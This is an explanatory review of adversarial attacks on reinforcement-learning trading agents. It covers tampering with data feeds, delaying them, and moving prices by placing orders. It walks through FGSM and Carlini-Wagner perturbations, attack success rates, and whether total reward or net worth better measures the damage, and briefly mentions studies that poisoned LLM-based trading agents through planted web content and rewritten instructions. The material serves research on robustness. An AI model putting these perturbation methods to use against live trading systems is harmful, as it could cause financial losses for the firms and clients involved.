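# Measuring the damage of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning trading agents

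## Trading agents that learn from reward, and how they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. A trading agent reads market data, decides whether to buy or sell, and is scored on how its trades turn out. It learns its trading rules rather than having them written by hand, and stores them in the weights of a neural network. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can produce a quite different output, which for a trading agent means a different trade. Researchers who work on adversarial attacks study how an outsider could deliberately cause bad trades and how much harm those trades would do.

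Banks already use reinforcement learning, mostly to execute trades rather than to decide what to own. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* explains that the Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden system uses deep reinforcement learning to carry out client orders. The client decides how many shares to buy or sell within a time window, and Aiden decides how many to trade at each moment and is rewarded for getting good prices. The trade publication Risk.net, in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, reported that Aiden was live for equities and that an extension to currencies and interest rates was planned. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, says that firms may use self-learning algorithms to generate signals and execute orders, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and usually remains subject to approvals that people designed. Human traders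 expect this to remain the case for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). The agents in most attack experiments choose their own positions with nobody checking, so they have more freedom than most of the learned software now used in markets.

### An agent that can buy, wait or sell

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) trained a simple agent that trades on Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. Each minute, the agent can buy a share, wait, or sell the share it holds. It can hold at most one share.

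At each step, the agent receives an observation, which here contains the last ten minutes of prices (each minute's high, low and close relative to its open), a marker for whether the agent has bought a share, and the profit or loss on its current position. The agent then picks an action. The environment, here a program that replays recorded prices, carries out the action, returns a reward and supplies the next observation. The reward reflects the percentage gain or loss on a trade, less commission. An episode lasts about 250 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the total reward.

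The rule that leads from observation to action is the policy. A good policy cannot look only at the next reward, because buying costs a commission now and pays off, if it ever does, when the agent sells. Many methods therefore estimate an action value, written Q. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the sum of rewards to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

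Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Faghan and colleagues set it to 0.99 for this agent, so a reward that arrives a hundred minutes later keeps a little over a third of its weight.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the observation as input and estimates Q for each action. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step, or r + γ·max Q(s′, a′). The training algorithm compares the network's estimate with this target and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. Successive minutes of market data are very similar, which disrupts learning, so the algorithm trains on random batches drawn from a memory of past steps (up to 100,000 here). It also computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 1,000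 steps, because a target that moves with every update tends to make the policy swing back and forth.

After training, the network produces three estimates each minute, one each for waiting, buying and selling, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimates are 0.42 for waiting, 0.40 for buying and 0.10 for selling, so the agent waits. If an attacker alters the price data slightly, so that the estimate for waiting drops to 0.40 and the estimate for buying rises to 0.41, the agent buys. This small change in the estimates is enough because the action depends only on which one is largest.

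DQN is an old design for the field, but researchers still build on it. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Lillo, 2026) uses a descendant of DQN for market making, which means continuously offering to buy and to sell. The main alternative is the actor-critic method, which trains an actor to choose actions alongside a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions guide the actor's training.

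Some agents see the order book as well as prices. The order book lists the unfilled buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks) at each price. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) studies agents that receive the ten best bids and ten best asks with their quantities, their own cash and shares, and three standard indicators computed from past prices. The agents receive 45 numbers per step, and other traders' orders directly determine 40 of them.

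### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can influence a trained, running agent in two main ways. They can interfere with the data on its way to the agent, or they can influence the market that the data come from.

Faghan and colleagues mapped the first route. A trading agent receives data from exchanges, from providers of market indicators and sometimes from social media, and software turns these data into the agent's observation. An attacker who gets between the source and the agent can replace the true observation with a slightly altered one. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and the small deliberate change is called the perturbation. An attacker who cannot alter the data may still be able to delay them by flooding the connection with traffic, so that the agent acts at 10:31 on prices from 10:30, for example. The numbers it receives are then genuine but out of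 date, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the agent's neural network.

The literature disagrees about how easily an attacker could reach the data feed. Faghan and colleagues cite an industry-sponsored review, now several years old, in which 64% of the trading applications examined used unencrypted channels for authentication and trading data, and many checked security certificates poorly. Ataiefard and Hemmati consider the main exchange systems almost unreachable from outside and direct access to the agent's input close to infeasible. These views can both be right, because the review looked at the software on the trader's side, while Ataiefard and Hemmati's argument concerns the exchange. A professional firm with a private line to the exchange is a much harder target than someone running a downloaded bot at home.

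Social media and news are easier to reach than either. AFM warns that attackers can distort the data points that models use without touching the price. It also gives an example of how quickly a false report can move the market, though it does not attribute the report to an attacker. In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely reported that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story.

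In the second route, the attacker opens a trading account and places orders, without breaking into any system. A purchase takes shares out of the order book and can push up the best available price, while an unfilled order adds to the visible demand or supply. The victim's next observation reflects the attacker's orders, but the data is accurate, so a check that it arrived intact would pass. Market rules forbid some forms of this, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders with no wish to trade on them, to create an appearance of demand or supply and so move the price. Ataiefard and Hemmati are concerned that an attacker can look like any other legal participant. Unlike someone who tampers with a data feed, such an attacker has to pay for the trades.

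The two routes also cause harm differently, which affects any measurement of the damage. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that alter observations from attacks that alter the environment's dynamics, meaning how one situation leads to the next. A false observation doesn't change the real market, and it can affect what follows only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. Placing orders in the market is an attack on the dynamics, because it changes real prices. The victim may then lose money even when it makes the same decisions it would have made anyway, because the same purchase now costs more, and a count of changed decisions would miss that loss.

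Faghan and colleagues consider the reward channel less exposed to attack because it usually depends on bank accounts and portfolio records inside the firm. An agent also uses the reward function only during training, as Schott and colleagues point out. Once the weights stop changing, a false reward would corrupt the records but not change any trades. This protection is lost if a firm keeps retraining its agent on recent results, as some trading firms do, because a false reward could then affect the agent's later behaviour.

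An attacker could also target the account record. The buy-wait-sell agent observes its own position and profit, so falsifying those entries could mislead it just as a false price could. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested this kind of tampering on trading agents built on language models, which use a different technology but also depend on knowing what they own. A corrupted record turned one agent's total return of 0.91% into a loss of 61.02%. Another agent's return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%, which shows that tampering can reach an agent without making it lose money.

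### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the agent. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to the input will shift the output most. Schott and colleagues call white-box attacks the greatest threat to neural networks. Faghan and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge throughout. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the agent's inputs and outputs. With patience, however, the attacker can collect enough pairs of observation and action to train an imitation of the agent, design a white-box attack on the imitation, and then try it on the original.

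Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, and the term covers attackers with quite different amounts of information. Ataiefard and Hemmati's attacker does not know the victim's code, network design, weights or training method, but does know the state of the market and the victim's actions. They argue that many platforms make such actions public. During training, however, their attacker is rewarded partly for shifting the probabilities that the victim's network assigns to its actions, which an ordinary market participant would not see. It is therefore safer to check exactly what information the attacker had in each experiment than to rely on the label.

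An attacker's knowledge of the network is also separate from their access to the system. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of trading systems in which several AI agents work together, compares an attacker who only plants false content on websites the agents read with one who can rewrite the instructions of an agent inside the system. Neither attacker knows the models' weights, but the second has much more access to the system.

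Attacks also differ in their goals. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the agent takes any action other than the one it would have taken on the true observation. A targeted attack succeeds only if the agent takes a particular action chosen by the attacker. Against the buy-wait-sell agent, Faghan and colleagues chose the action with the lowest Q at that moment, which was the worst action by the network's own estimate. This is a sensible choice, but Q is a forecast of discounted reward, and the action may still turn out to be profitable.

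An attack can succeed in changing an agent's decision and still have no effect on its account. For example, a perturbation might turn "wait" into "sell" when the buy-wait-sell agent, which can hold only one share, has none to sell. The sell order then does nothing.

### The clean run and the attacked run

Researchers measure the effect of an attack by running one trained agent twice on the same market data, once without interference (the clean run) and once under attack (the attacked run). The effect is the difference between the two results. Without the clean run, researchers could not tell how much of a loss the attack caused, because a trading agent can also lose money when nobody interferes.

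When the attacker falsifies data, the clean and attacked runs are easy to compare because both use the same recorded prices, which do not respond to anything the agent does. The runs can still diverge after a single changed decision. If the attack makes the agent buy a share at noon, the agent still holds it a minute later, so its next observation and its options differ from those in the clean run. When the attacker places orders, recorded prices are unsuitable because they cannot react to those orders. Ataiefard and Hemmati instead ran the same market simulation twice in parallel, with the attacker present in only one copy. Prices in the two copies diverge once the attacker starts to trade.

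In either setting, one bad decision may not cause a lasting loss. Ataiefard and Hemmati point out that the victim may make up for a poor trade with later ones. How damaging an attack appears can therefore depend on how long the run lasts and when the result is measured.

The damage from an attack can be measured by comparing a clean run with an attacked one. One can count the steps at which the agent's action changed, compare total reward, or compare final net worth, which is the agent's cash plus its holdings at market prices. Faghan and colleagues plotted both reward and net worth for one of their agents and found that their attacks affected its net worth in ways that total reward did not necessarily reflect. This leaves open which measure should be used to judge the damage.

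## How reward and net worth are computed, and when they part

An agent's designer chooses the reward formula, which may track the account's value closely or barely at all. The designer has much less choice in how to compute net worth. Whether total reward can stand in for money therefore depends on the formula, and researchers use several.

### Measures of money

For an agent that holds cash and one or more assets, net worth at step t is

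W_t = cash_t + Σ (units of asset i held at t × price of asset i at t)

Accumulated portfolio value is the final net worth divided by the initial net worth, W_T / W_0. An account that grows from 10,000 to 11,000 has an accumulated portfolio value of 1.10. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an annual return, which is the percentage gain multiplied by 252, the number of trading days in a year, and divided by the number of days in the test. All of these figures rank runs in the same order if the runs have equal length and start with the same sum.

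Net worth is an estimate, because the agent might not be able to sell its holdings at the prices used to value them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) assumes that every trade goes through immediately at the last price and does not move the market. Its agent trades cryptocurrencies against Bitcoin, so net worth is measured, unusually, in Bitcoin and can rise even when its dollar value falls.

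Maximum drawdown measures how far the account fell along the way. In the notation used here, the definition in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) is

MDD = the largest value of (W_t − W_u) / W_t, where step u comes after step t

An account that goes from 10,000 to 12,000, then to 9,000 and finally to 11,000 ends with a gain of 10% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) tested two agents on Tesla shares from August 2025 to April 2026. The agents had similar gains, 54.96% and 52.62%, but their maximum drawdowns were 19.20% and 35.76%. The second agent had bet against Tesla while the price was rising, and its account fell from 100,000 dollars to roughly 75,000 before recovering. An attack that caused a temporary loss like this would barely show in final net worth.

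The Sharpe ratio uses the return at each step, ρ_t = W_t / W_{t−1} − 1:

Sharpe ratio = (average ρ − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of ρ

Researchers compute the Sharpe ratio in different ways. Neagu and colleagues set the risk-free rate to zero and annualise the result, while Xia and colleagues' formula has neither a risk-free rate nor annualisation. Annualising a daily ratio multiplies it by √252, or about 16, so the same trades could have a ratio of 0.1 in one paper and 1.6 in another. Negative ratios need separate care because higher volatility brings them closer to zero, which makes them look better.

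### Rewards that add up to the change in net worth

The simplest reward is the change in portfolio value, r_t = W_t − W_{t−1}. Ataiefard and Hemmati use it for two of their three victims, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) defines reward in the same way. Over an episode the sum is

(W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_T − W_{T−1}) = W_T − W_0

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain (a telescoping sum). In the example above, the rewards are 2,000, −3,000 and 2,000, which add up to the 1,000 that the account gained. An attack that lowers this agent's total reward by 400 also lowers its final net worth by 400. Like final net worth, total reward therefore doesn't reflect the fall to 9,000.

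Many agents receive the logarithmic return instead, r_t = ln(W_t / W_{t−1}). Returns compound by multiplication, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is why Liu and Yang (2025) use it as a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*. Over a run, the rewards add up to ln(W_T / W_0). Jiang and colleagues show that this still holds with commissions if the program deducts them from the portfolio before it computes the return. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, total reward and final net worth rank runs with the same starting sum in the same order. A drop in total reward can also be converted into money. If an attack lowers the total from 0.20 to 0.15, the attacked account ends with e^(−0.05) times the net worth of the clean one, or about 4.9% less.

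This agreement holds for single runs but can fail for averages over several runs. Suppose an account starts each run at 100. Under attack A it ends at 50 in one run and 200 in another, and under attack B it ends at 110 in both. Average net worth is 125 under A and 110 under B, which makes B look more harmful, but the average logarithmic reward is 0 under A and about 0.095 under B, which makes A look more harmful.

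Neagu and colleagues subtract the market's own logarithmic return at each step, so that the agent earns reward only for beating a trader who buys the asset and holds it. They call this the alpha reward. Its sum also telescopes:

total reward = ln(W_T / W_0) − ln(c_T / c_0)

Here c is the price of the asset. On a single set of recorded prices, the second term is the same for every run, so total reward ranks the runs in the same order as net worth. Across markets, the two rankings can differ. Their best agent gained only 1.58% on Bitcoin, but it would score higher than the same type of agent that gained 54.96% on Tesla, because Bitcoin fell by 34.27% while Tesla rose by 16.45%. The total alpha rewards would be about 0.44 on Bitcoin and 0.29 on Tesla.

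The alpha reward is also a poor measure of damage when the attacker trades in the victim's market. Neagu and colleagues assume that the agent's actions do not affect prices, but subtracting the market term is harmless only if nothing else makes prices differ between the runs being compared. If an attacker pushes the price down by 5% and the victim holds only that asset, the victim loses 5% of its net worth. The market term falls by the same amount, so the total reward does not change.

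### Profit that counts only when the agent sells

Faghan and colleagues' buy-wait-sell agent receives its percentage profit or loss as reward only when it sells. Until then, its reward reflects only the commission. If the agent buys a share at 100 and still holds it when the price is 80, its net worth has fallen by 20, but its reward does not yet include any of that loss.

An attack can exploit this gap by accident. Suppose that the agent buys at 100 in both the clean run and the attacked run. In the clean run it sells at 95. In the attacked run a perturbation turns that sale into "wait", and the episode ends with the share unsold at 80. Leaving commission aside, the results are:

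| | Total reward | Change in net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | −5 | −5 |
| Attacked run | 0 | −20 |

The attack raised the agent's total reward but quadrupled its financial loss. If the program forced a sale at the end of every episode, the attacked run's reward would also fall to −20 and the two measures would agree in this example.

Reward and net worth could still differ over several trades, because this reward adds up percentages of different purchase prices. An agent that buys at 100 and sells at 110 earns 10 points. If it later buys at 200 and sells at 182, it loses 9 points. Its total reward is +1, but its net worth has fallen by 8, because it made 10 on the first trade and lost 18 on the second. Prices rarely move that much within a 250-minute episode, so the distortion in one episode is usually small. It can grow over longer periods, and Faghan and colleagues plot this agent's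 total reward over more than 30,000 steps.

### A Sharpe ratio paid at every step

A designer who wants steady profits may pay the agent a Sharpe ratio at every step, computed over its recent returns. TensorTrade, the open-source framework behind Faghan and colleagues' second agent, offers a reward of this kind. When all the recent returns are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the ratio has no value, so programmers add a small constant ε to the denominator:

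r_t = average recent return / (standard deviation of recent returns + ε)

The size of ε can change which run scores higher. The table compares three accounts that start at 10,000, with the ratio computed over three returns and a risk-free rate of zero.

| Returns | Final net worth | Ratio with ε = 10⁻⁹ | Ratio with ε = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 10,030 | about 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
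| 3%, −1%, 2% | 10,401 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 0.03%, −0.01%, 0.02% | 10,004 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The first account has no deviation at all, so its ratio is 0.001 divided by ε. With ε at 10⁻⁹ that is a million, and one such step would outweigh anything the second account could earn in an ordinary episode, even though the second account made about thirteen times as much money. With ε at 10⁻² the second account scores higher. The two orders switch at an ε of about 0.0014. (The 0.78 comes from dividing the squared deviations by three. Dividing by two, the usual correction for a small sample, gives 0.64.)

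The third account in the table shows a problem unrelated to ε. It has the same trades as the second account but with a hundredth of the money, and the rest stays in cash. Its average return and standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so their ratio is the same. An attack that made an agent trade far too little could therefore remove nearly all of its profit while barely changing this reward.

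Adding up the ratios creates a further distortion, because successive ratios share many of the same returns. In the second account, the ratio is 0.50 after two returns and 0.78 after three. If the reward at each of these steps is the ratio itself, the total is 1.28 and the first two returns are counted twice. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by rewarding only the change in the ratio, which is 0.28 at the last step here. These rewards add up to the Sharpe ratio of the whole episode. The agent must also observe the running average of its returns, the running average of their squares, and the number of returns so far, because the next reward depends on them.

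An older solution is the differential Sharpe ratio, which rewards each return according to how much it would move a running estimate of the ratio. Liu and Yang write it as

D_t = (B·ΔA − ½·A·ΔB) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

where A and B are the previous running averages of the returns and of their squares, and ΔA and ΔB are proportional to the gaps between the newest values and those averages. The denominator again approaches zero when returns are steady. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses a version with a minimum value under the deviation, subtracts a penalty for growing drawdown, and multiplies the result by a scaling factor.

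Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, object that an agent trained on the differential ratio is not maximising the exact ratio. Evidence that this matters in practice is mixed. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500. On the training years, agents trained on the exact ratio reached 13.33, against 10.51 for the differential version, but on later test years there was no real difference (0.51 against 0.53). Tang and colleagues, using the same market environment and their own method for optimising the exact ratio, report 1.12 against 0.29 on test data. That advantage is uncertain, because they used five random seeds and the standard deviations were around 1. Total reward would not measure money under either approach, since the accounts that end at 10,401 and 10,004 have the same exact ratio.

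### Why a drop in reward has no unit of money

A reward can also change size without changing the agent's best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, examined which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same, and one of these is multiplying it by a positive constant. If a designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, every action value Q also grows by a factor of 1,000, so the action with the largest Q stays the same. An attack that changes the agent's trades in the same way will still cost the same amount of money, but a drop of 0.5 in total reward becomes a drop of 500.

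Faghan and colleagues note that DQN normalises rewards to between −1 and +1 because large values can make training unstable. Two agents trained on differently scaled rewards may therefore learn different policies, even though the same policy is best for both.

The other harmless change is potential-based shaping, in which the designer adds a term that depends on where the agent was and where it is now:

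F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, and the potential Φ can be any function of the situation. Without discounting, the added rewards cancel around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles, which is the intuition given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

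With profit counted in money and no discounting, the change in net worth at each step equals the profit booked on selling plus a shaping term. The shaping term is the change in the potential Φ, which is the unrealised profit on the share that the agent holds. Suppose the agent buys at 100 and the price falls to 80. The booked profit is zero and Φ falls by 20, so net worth falls by 20. When the agent then sells at 80, it books a loss of 20, but Φ rises from −20 to zero, so net worth does not change. Over an episode that starts without a share, total booked profit and the total change in net worth differ by exactly the unrealised profit at the end, which is zero if the agent always finishes without a share. If an episode can end with a share unsold, shaping no longer guarantees that the two rewards have the same best policies, and an agent rewarded for booked profit has a reason to keep a losing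 share until the end.

Some additions deliberately change what the agent should do. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) uses the reward

r_t = 0.0001 × (W_t − W_{t−1}) / W_0 − 0.1 × (current drawdown from the peak)²

With these constants, a day on which the agent gains 1% of its initial capital adds 0.000001 to its reward, before any penalty. A day spent 10% below the peak subtracts 0.001, a thousand times as much. If the agent sold everything at that point and stayed in cash, its net worth would stay constant, but it would still lose 0.001 of reward every day. Its total reward would depend mostly on how deep and how long its drawdowns were.

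Reporting the drop as a percentage of the clean run's reward cancels a constant multiplier in the reward, but not an added term. Suppose an attack lowers the sum of logarithmic returns from 0.20 to 0.15, a drop of 25%. If the market's logarithmic return over the same period was 0.14, the alpha reward, which subtracts the market's return, falls from 0.06 to 0.01. That is a drop of 83% for the same trades and the same loss of money.

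### The sum in training and the sum in the results

The telescoping above uses an undiscounted sum of rewards. In training, the agent usually maximises the discounted sum, and discounting prevents the intermediate values from cancelling. Suppose an agent gains 100 during a 250-step episode, and its reward at each step is the change in portfolio value. The undiscounted sum is 100 regardless of when the gain comes. With the buy-wait-sell agent's γ of 0.99, the discounted sum is 100 if the gain comes at the first step and about 8 if it comes at the last. Faghan and colleagues use a γ of 0.9999 for their TensorTrade agent, which would make the discounted sum about 98 for a gain at the last step.

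Agents trained on the alpha reward were also maximising a sum that differed from the reported profit, in both its weights and its costs. Neagu and colleagues link the reward to final outperformance for an undiscounted episode, but they trained with a γ of either 0.95 or 0.99. At 0.95, a reward that arrives 90 trading days later has about 1% of its original weight. They also charged the agents 0.2% per change of position during training and nothing in the tests, to match the rules of the competition they had entered.

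Discounting also affects the result of a targeted attack, because the action with the lowest Q may only postpone a profit. If the agent sells 100 steps later at the same price, the profit adds much less to the discounted sum, but the undiscounted total and the final net worth are unchanged.

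## How false observations are built, and how often they change the action

Faghan and colleagues falsified data in three ways. A false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, so for two of these methods they counted how often the action changed. They attacked two DQN traders, the buy-wait-sell agent and the TensorTrade agent, which starts with 10,000 dollars and 10 bitcoin.

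For each of the last 20 hours, the TensorTrade agent observes the logarithmic change in the closing price and two indicators, MACD and RSI. MACD is the gap between a fast and a slow moving average of the price, and RSI compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the agent's 181 actions is to wait, and the other 180 combine buying or selling with a trade size and with levels at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

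The attacker alters only the newest entry in the agent's window, which is one minute's prices (a bar) for the simple agent and one hour's three numbers for the TensorTrade agent. At each step, the attacker attempts this with a fixed probability, from 0.01 to 1. If a computed change alters the action, the false entry stays in the window as the window slides forward, and can also influence later decisions.

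### Sending the previous bar again

In the delay attack, the agent receives the entry from step t − 1 as if it belonged to step t. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network but cannot choose the size of the error. In a quiet market the stale bar is almost the same as the true one, but after a sudden fall the agent has not yet received the bar that shows the fall.

Faghan and colleagues plotted total reward under delay but did not count how many actions the delay changed. They argue that an action chosen on stale data cannot earn more than the best action at that step. But a trained network does not always choose the best action even on true data, so a delay can raise the reward by luck.

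### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the true input, and y is the output the attacker wants to move the network away from. For a trading agent, y is the action it would take on true data. The loss J grows as the network's output moves away from y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether a small increase in each input number would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each number moves up or down by the same amount ε. In a targeted attack, y is the action the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus.

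Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes to an input can fool a network because the network behaves almost linearly near that input. If n input values each change by ε in the most harmful direction and the weights have average size m, the output changes by about ε·m·n. An image can have hundreds of thousands of values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Faghan and colleagues' attacker can change only three values per time step, which makes success less certain.

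The attack on the simple agent began with an ε of 0.0001 and tried larger values, up to 0.001, if the action did not change. The bars give prices relative to the minute's opening price, so these values are 0.01% to 0.1% of that price.

After each step, the program corrects any bar that could not exist. Prices are measured from the open, so the high cannot be negative, the low cannot be positive, and the close must lie between them. These corrections ignore the gradient, so they can undo the change that would have altered the action.

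One of the paper's successful examples, from step 894, shows both parts of the method. The prices below assume the minute opened at 1,000.

| | True value | False value | True price | False price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Low | −0.0035 | −0.0045 | 996.5 | 995.5 |
| Close | −0.0035 | −0.0025 | 996.5 | 997.5 |

The low and the close each moved by 0.001, the largest step allowed, in opposite directions. The high did not move, probably because FGSM pushed it below zero and the correction put it back. In the true data for that minute, the price fell and closed at its low, while in the false data it fell further and then recovered almost half of the loss. The agent switched from action 1 to action 0 (the actions are listed only by number in the table).

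Faghan and colleagues gave each feature i of the TensorTrade agent its own scaling factor kᵢ, because RSI can reach 100 while an hourly price change is often a few thousandths. Each feature moves by ε·kᵢ in the chosen direction, with ε between 0.1 and 3. They state factors of 0.01 for the price change, 0.01 for MACD and 0.1 for RSI, but their printed examples do not match these. At step 105 the three features move by 0.03, 3 and 0.3, which implies a factor of 1 for MACD. In the same example, an almost flat hour becomes a fall of about 3%, so the changes were not always subtle.

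### A search for the smallest change

FGSM fixes the size of the step in advance. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. Zᵢ is the network's score for output i, and a DQN's action values can serve as these scores. The function f is positive while any other output scores higher than the target. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0, so f falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. A larger κ would require the target to score higher by a larger margin. The constant c sets how much weight goes to reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. The algorithm adjusts w instead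 of x′ because tanh lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every value of x′ between 0 and 1, the valid range for a pixel.

Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. Faghan and colleagues allowed at most 100 steps against the simple agent, to save computing time. The range from 0 to 1 also fits market data badly, since a bar's relative low is never above zero. For the TensorTrade agent, they instead scaled the computed change and added it to the true data, and they describe this form of the attack as weaker.

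The printed results are odd for a method designed to find small changes. In all ten examples for the simple agent, the false high and close are 0.0002 or 0.0003 above the open, and the false low is either equal to the open or the same distance below it. At step 4735, the true bar closed 0.71% above its open, while the false one closed 0.02% above. That difference of 0.69 percentage points is almost seven times the largest step FGSM was allowed. The attack seems to have flattened each minute's bar rather than found the nearest bar that would change the action.

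### How often the action changed

The action-change rate is the share of attacked steps at which the agent's action differs from its action on the true observation. It has no unit and does not depend on the reward formula, so it avoids some of the problems of total reward. For non-targeted attacks on the simple agent, Faghan and colleagues' counts of attempts and failures give these rates:

| Chance of attack per step | FGSM: changed / attempts | Carlini-Wagner: changed / attempts |
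|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 280 / 286 (98%) | 166 / 329 (50%) |
| 0.1 | 3,173 / 3,349 (95%) | 1,265 / 3,016 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 12,489 / 15,818 (79%) | 6,621 / 15,979 (41%) |
| 1 | 21,001 / 31,779 (66%) | 13,063 / 31,779 (41%) |

When the attacker tried at every step, FGSM failed 10,778 times and Carlini-Wagner failed 18,716 times. Carlini-Wagner did better on images, where it reached its target every time, while FGSM, with an average target, did so for 42% of handwritten digits. The short search and the unsuitable range probably contributed to this reversal, so the 41% reflects this implementation more than the method.

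FGSM's success rate also falls when the attacker tries more often, from 98% when attacks are rare to 66% when they come every minute. Faghan and colleagues do not explain the decline. False bars left in the window by earlier successes may contribute, because they change the input that the next attempt starts from.

Both attacks were tried against the TensorTrade agent at nearly every step but rarely succeeded. FGSM succeeded in 6 of 242 attempts (about 2.5%) and Carlini-Wagner in 6 of 246 (about 2.4%). These few successes still affected the agent's reward and net worth.

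### What counts as a failure

The simple agent's 66% and the TensorTrade agent's 2.5% are based on different definitions of success. For the simple agent, any change of action counted as a success. For the TensorTrade agent, the attack had to change the type of action, for example from buying to selling or waiting. Faghan and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it turned an order to sell a tenth of the balance into an order to sell nearly all of it. They accept that a looser definition would also be valid, but don't report a count for it. The agents' data and the size of the perturbations also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition.

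The number of attempts also depends on a definition. Faghan and colleagues did not attack when an earlier false hour, still in the window, had already changed the agent's action. They recorded that no change was needed at these steps, of which there were seven for FGSM and three for Carlini-Wagner. If these steps count as changed actions, the rates rise to 13 of 249 (5%) for FGSM and 9 of 249 (4%) for Carlini-Wagner.

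Targeted attacks show the largest effect of the definition. The target was the action with the lowest Q, and the results for attacks at every step on the simple agent were:

| Result | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Target action | 15,779 (50%) | 1,000 (3%) |
| Another changed action | 5,334 (17%) | 9,953 (31%) |
| No change | 10,666 (34%) | 20,826 (66%) |

The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the target action in 3% of attempts and changed the action at all in 34%. Flattened bars would help explain this gap, because it is hard to steer an agent towards different targets with nearly identical bars. In these runs, the program restored the agent's original action whenever the attack missed its target. The 9,953 changes to non-target actions therefore show how sensitive the network was, but they did not lead to any trades.

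The counts for targeted attacks on the TensorTrade agent are too unclear to give a rate. For FGSM, the paper lists 248 attempts at an attack probability of 0.1, 123 at 0.5 and 28 at 1. A run has about 250 steps, so these rows appear to be in reverse order. No attempt by either method produced the exact target among the 181 actions. In the row with 248 attempts, the column for partial successes, meaning the right type of action, lists 230, and the column for non-targeted changes lists 146. These add up to more than 248, so the columns must overlap or mean something else. The attack produced the right type of action 93% of the time if the 230 are partial successes, but 7% of the time if they are attempts that failed even this easier test.

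### One pattern for every minute

FGSM and Carlini-Wagner must compute a new change after each bar arrives, and in fast trading, prices may have moved by the time they finish. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, avoided this delay with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever data come next. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) notes that attacks using such patterns need much less computation than those that create a new one for each input.

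The attack targeted three neural networks, not reinforcement learning agents. The networks used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The algorithm builds the pattern from zero by going through past samples in batches. If the pattern makes the network predict a rise for too few samples in a batch, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would fix this, adds it, and shrinks the total back to the size limit if necessary. It stops when the pattern works on a large enough share of all the samples.

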